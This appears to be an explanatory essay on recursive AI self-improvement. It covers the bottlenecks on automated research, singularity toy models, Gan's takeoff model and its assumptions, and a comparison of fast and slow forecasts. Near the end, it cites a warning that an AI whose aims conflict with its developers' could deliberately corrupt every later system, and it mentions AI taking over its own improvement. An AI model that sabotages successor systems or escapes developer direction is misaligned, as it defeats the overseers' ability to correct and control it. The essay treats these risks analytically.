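Faster coding may have moved the bottleneck elsewhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review now limits Anthropic's work. This fits Amdahl's law, which says that the time taken by the other parts of a process limits how much speeding up one part can help. If half of a 100-day project is coding and half is review and experiments, even instant coding would only cut it to 50 days.

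Cunningham and colleagues expect bottlenecks like this to produce growth spurts. AI might rapidly improve the parts of training that are easy to check, then stall on the rest. Some of the easily checked parts also have limited room to improve. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

The more direct evidence comes from METR, which found that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. This is consistent with stronger feedback, but it doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because computing power and research spending were growing too. Separating these causes would require data that companies don't publish, including how much they spend running models for research and how much compute they used to train their newest models.

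### How fast an explosion could go

Some models of recursive improvement predict that capability will become infinite at a finite date. In a toy example, AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings take four years in total.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that this depends on the generation time, which is how long one cycle of the loop takes. However much capability each cycle adds, only a finite number of cycles can fit before any given date unless the cycles become arbitrarily short. Real cycles have a minimum length, because training a model or manufacturing a chip takes time.

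If no cycle in the toy example can be shorter than a month, the first five doublings take 46.5 months and each later one takes a month. Capability then grows exponentially instead of becoming infinite. This limit offers little reassurance, because twelve doublings a year would multiply capability by 4,096. Even a constant tenfold speed-up of AI research would produce a decade of progress every year.

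A simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), calibrated to trends in AI progress, produces a singularity within six years. It assumes full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors, and includes an economic loop in which higher output funds more research. The result shows what could follow from full automation but doesn't predict when full automation will happen.

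*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also objects that this approach measures computational efficiency. If efficiency rises without limit, a company can run as many AI workers as it likes, but they still might not be good at work whose quality no program can check. A singularity in efficiency therefore wouldn't guarantee superintelligence, because AI could remain below human level in some domains.

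### A takeoff model and its assumptions

A takeoff model describes how quickly AI moves from one advanced milestone to another. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses one to study how long rival countries could keep an agreement to pause AI development. The model starts with a system that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Capability F runs from 0 to 1 between these milestones, and its growth per month is

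θ × e^(ρF) × (xK)^ε

K is the amount of compute, and x is the share of it used for capability research. The exponent ε describes diminishing returns to compute, ρ describes how much research speeds up as models improve, and θ sets the overall pace.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the takeoff | 18 months | a scenario by the AI Futures Project |
| Growth of compute | doubles every 6 months | assumed |
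| Diminishing returns, ε | 0.5 | assumed |
| Research speed at the end, compared with the start | 10 times, for the same compute | assumed |
| Share of compute for capability research | 50% | imposed |
| Overall pace, θ | 0.0175 | fitted to give 18 months |

The 18-month takeoff is an input to the model, so the model is not evidence for a fast takeoff. Gan says the numbers describe a scenario, and repeats the main results with a 36-month takeoff.

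The model is more useful for seeing how the assumptions combine. Capability takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and only 3 more to reach the end. Removing only the speed-up from better models lengthens the modeled takeoff from 18 months to about 30. Stopping only the growth in compute lengthens it to about 32 months, and removing both lengthens it to almost seven years. Under these assumptions, growing compute matters about as much as AI's contribution to research.

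Cunningham and colleagues ask whether feedback is strong enough to keep accelerating progress without more compute, while Gan assumes both the feedback and more compute. Gan also uses a single number for capability and defines the end point as superiority in every scientific domain. This assumes that AI reaches superiority in all domains together, which is one of the main points in dispute. No benchmark measures F, so we can't use the model to tell how close a real system is to that end point.

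### Fast and slow forecasts

Forecasts of superintelligence often turn out to be forecasts of something else. These are some of the fast ones.

| Source | What would happen | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark | an AI could plausibly build its own successor without human help | at least 60% likely by the end of 2028 |
| AI Futures Project scenario | from automated machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every domain | 18 months |
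| Situational Awareness | effective compute grows by at least five orders of magnitude | a year, once AI automates AI research |
| Davidson and colleagues | a singularity, given full automation of software research | within six years |

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?* quotes the forecast by Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. His forecast is the only one in the table that gives a probability for a calendar date, but it is about automated AI research rather than superintelligence. In the example with three domains, automated AI research is closer to the event in year 2 than to the slowest domain's arrival in year 5 or year 8. Someone could therefore agree with Clark about 2028 and still expect superintelligence much later.

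The slow forecasts are less precise. Interconnects expects progress over the next few years to look more linear than exponential in hindsight, because friction weakens every step of the loop. Naam expects AI to improve very quickly compared with almost any other technology, but sees no sign of a sudden explosion to superintelligence soon. He notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next. Neither forecast rules out reaching superintelligence through steady progress. The blog Noahpinion, which published Naam's essay, takes no position on whether there will be an explosion, but expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most or all dimensions soon.

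According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described three possible futures: progress stalls, AI makes small companies vastly more productive while people still choose the direction, or AI completely takes over its own improvement. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because it sees no flattening so far, and it places itself in the second future. The lack of flattening is weak evidence against a stall, since an S-shaped curve looks exponential until it nears the middle.

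A forecast is easier to check if it specifies the domains, the human standard in each one, and how many domains may lag. A forecaster who expects AI research to speed up progress in the other domains should also say which ones and by how much. After a year or two, we could see whether progress in those domains had sped up.

### How capability and generality affect risk

These trends also matter for the safety of systems short of superintelligence. Burden and Hernández-Orallo argue that more capable systems are harder to anticipate, while more general ones take longer to check but fail more predictably.

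The agent characteristic curves from earlier illustrate this. Step and Flat both have a capability of 6 on a scale of 10, but Step solves everything up to difficulty 6 and nothing harder, while Flat solves 60% of tasks at every difficulty. Suppose the overseers can understand solutions only up to difficulty 6. They can then follow every solution Step produces. Flat is less general, and it surprises them more at both ends of the scale because it solves 60% of the harder tasks and fails 40% of the easiest ones.

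But low generality can also protect people, because a system can't cause harm through abilities it doesn't have. Stockfish is superhuman at chess but harmless, because chess is all it can do. This protection depends on the domain, since a system that was superhuman only at breaking into computers would still be very dangerous.

AI research is another domain where a narrow system could still be dangerous, because a system that designs its successors can pass its faults on to them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that a single AI whose aims conflicted with those of its developers could deliberately corrupt every later system. Recursive improvement could also increase capability faster than safety research advances. If each new model were a much larger jump in capability than the last, society would have less chance to learn from the problems of intermediate systems.

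The speed of progress can therefore add risk separately from the level of capability. In Gan's model, the monthly danger has one part that depends on the current system's capability and another that depends on how quickly capability is rising. Safety research reduces both. The model's 75% chance of catastrophe for development at full speed, like the 18 months, is an input from the AI Futures Project's scenario. The formula has no separate term for generality, so it treats a narrow system and a broad one with the same F as equally dangerous.
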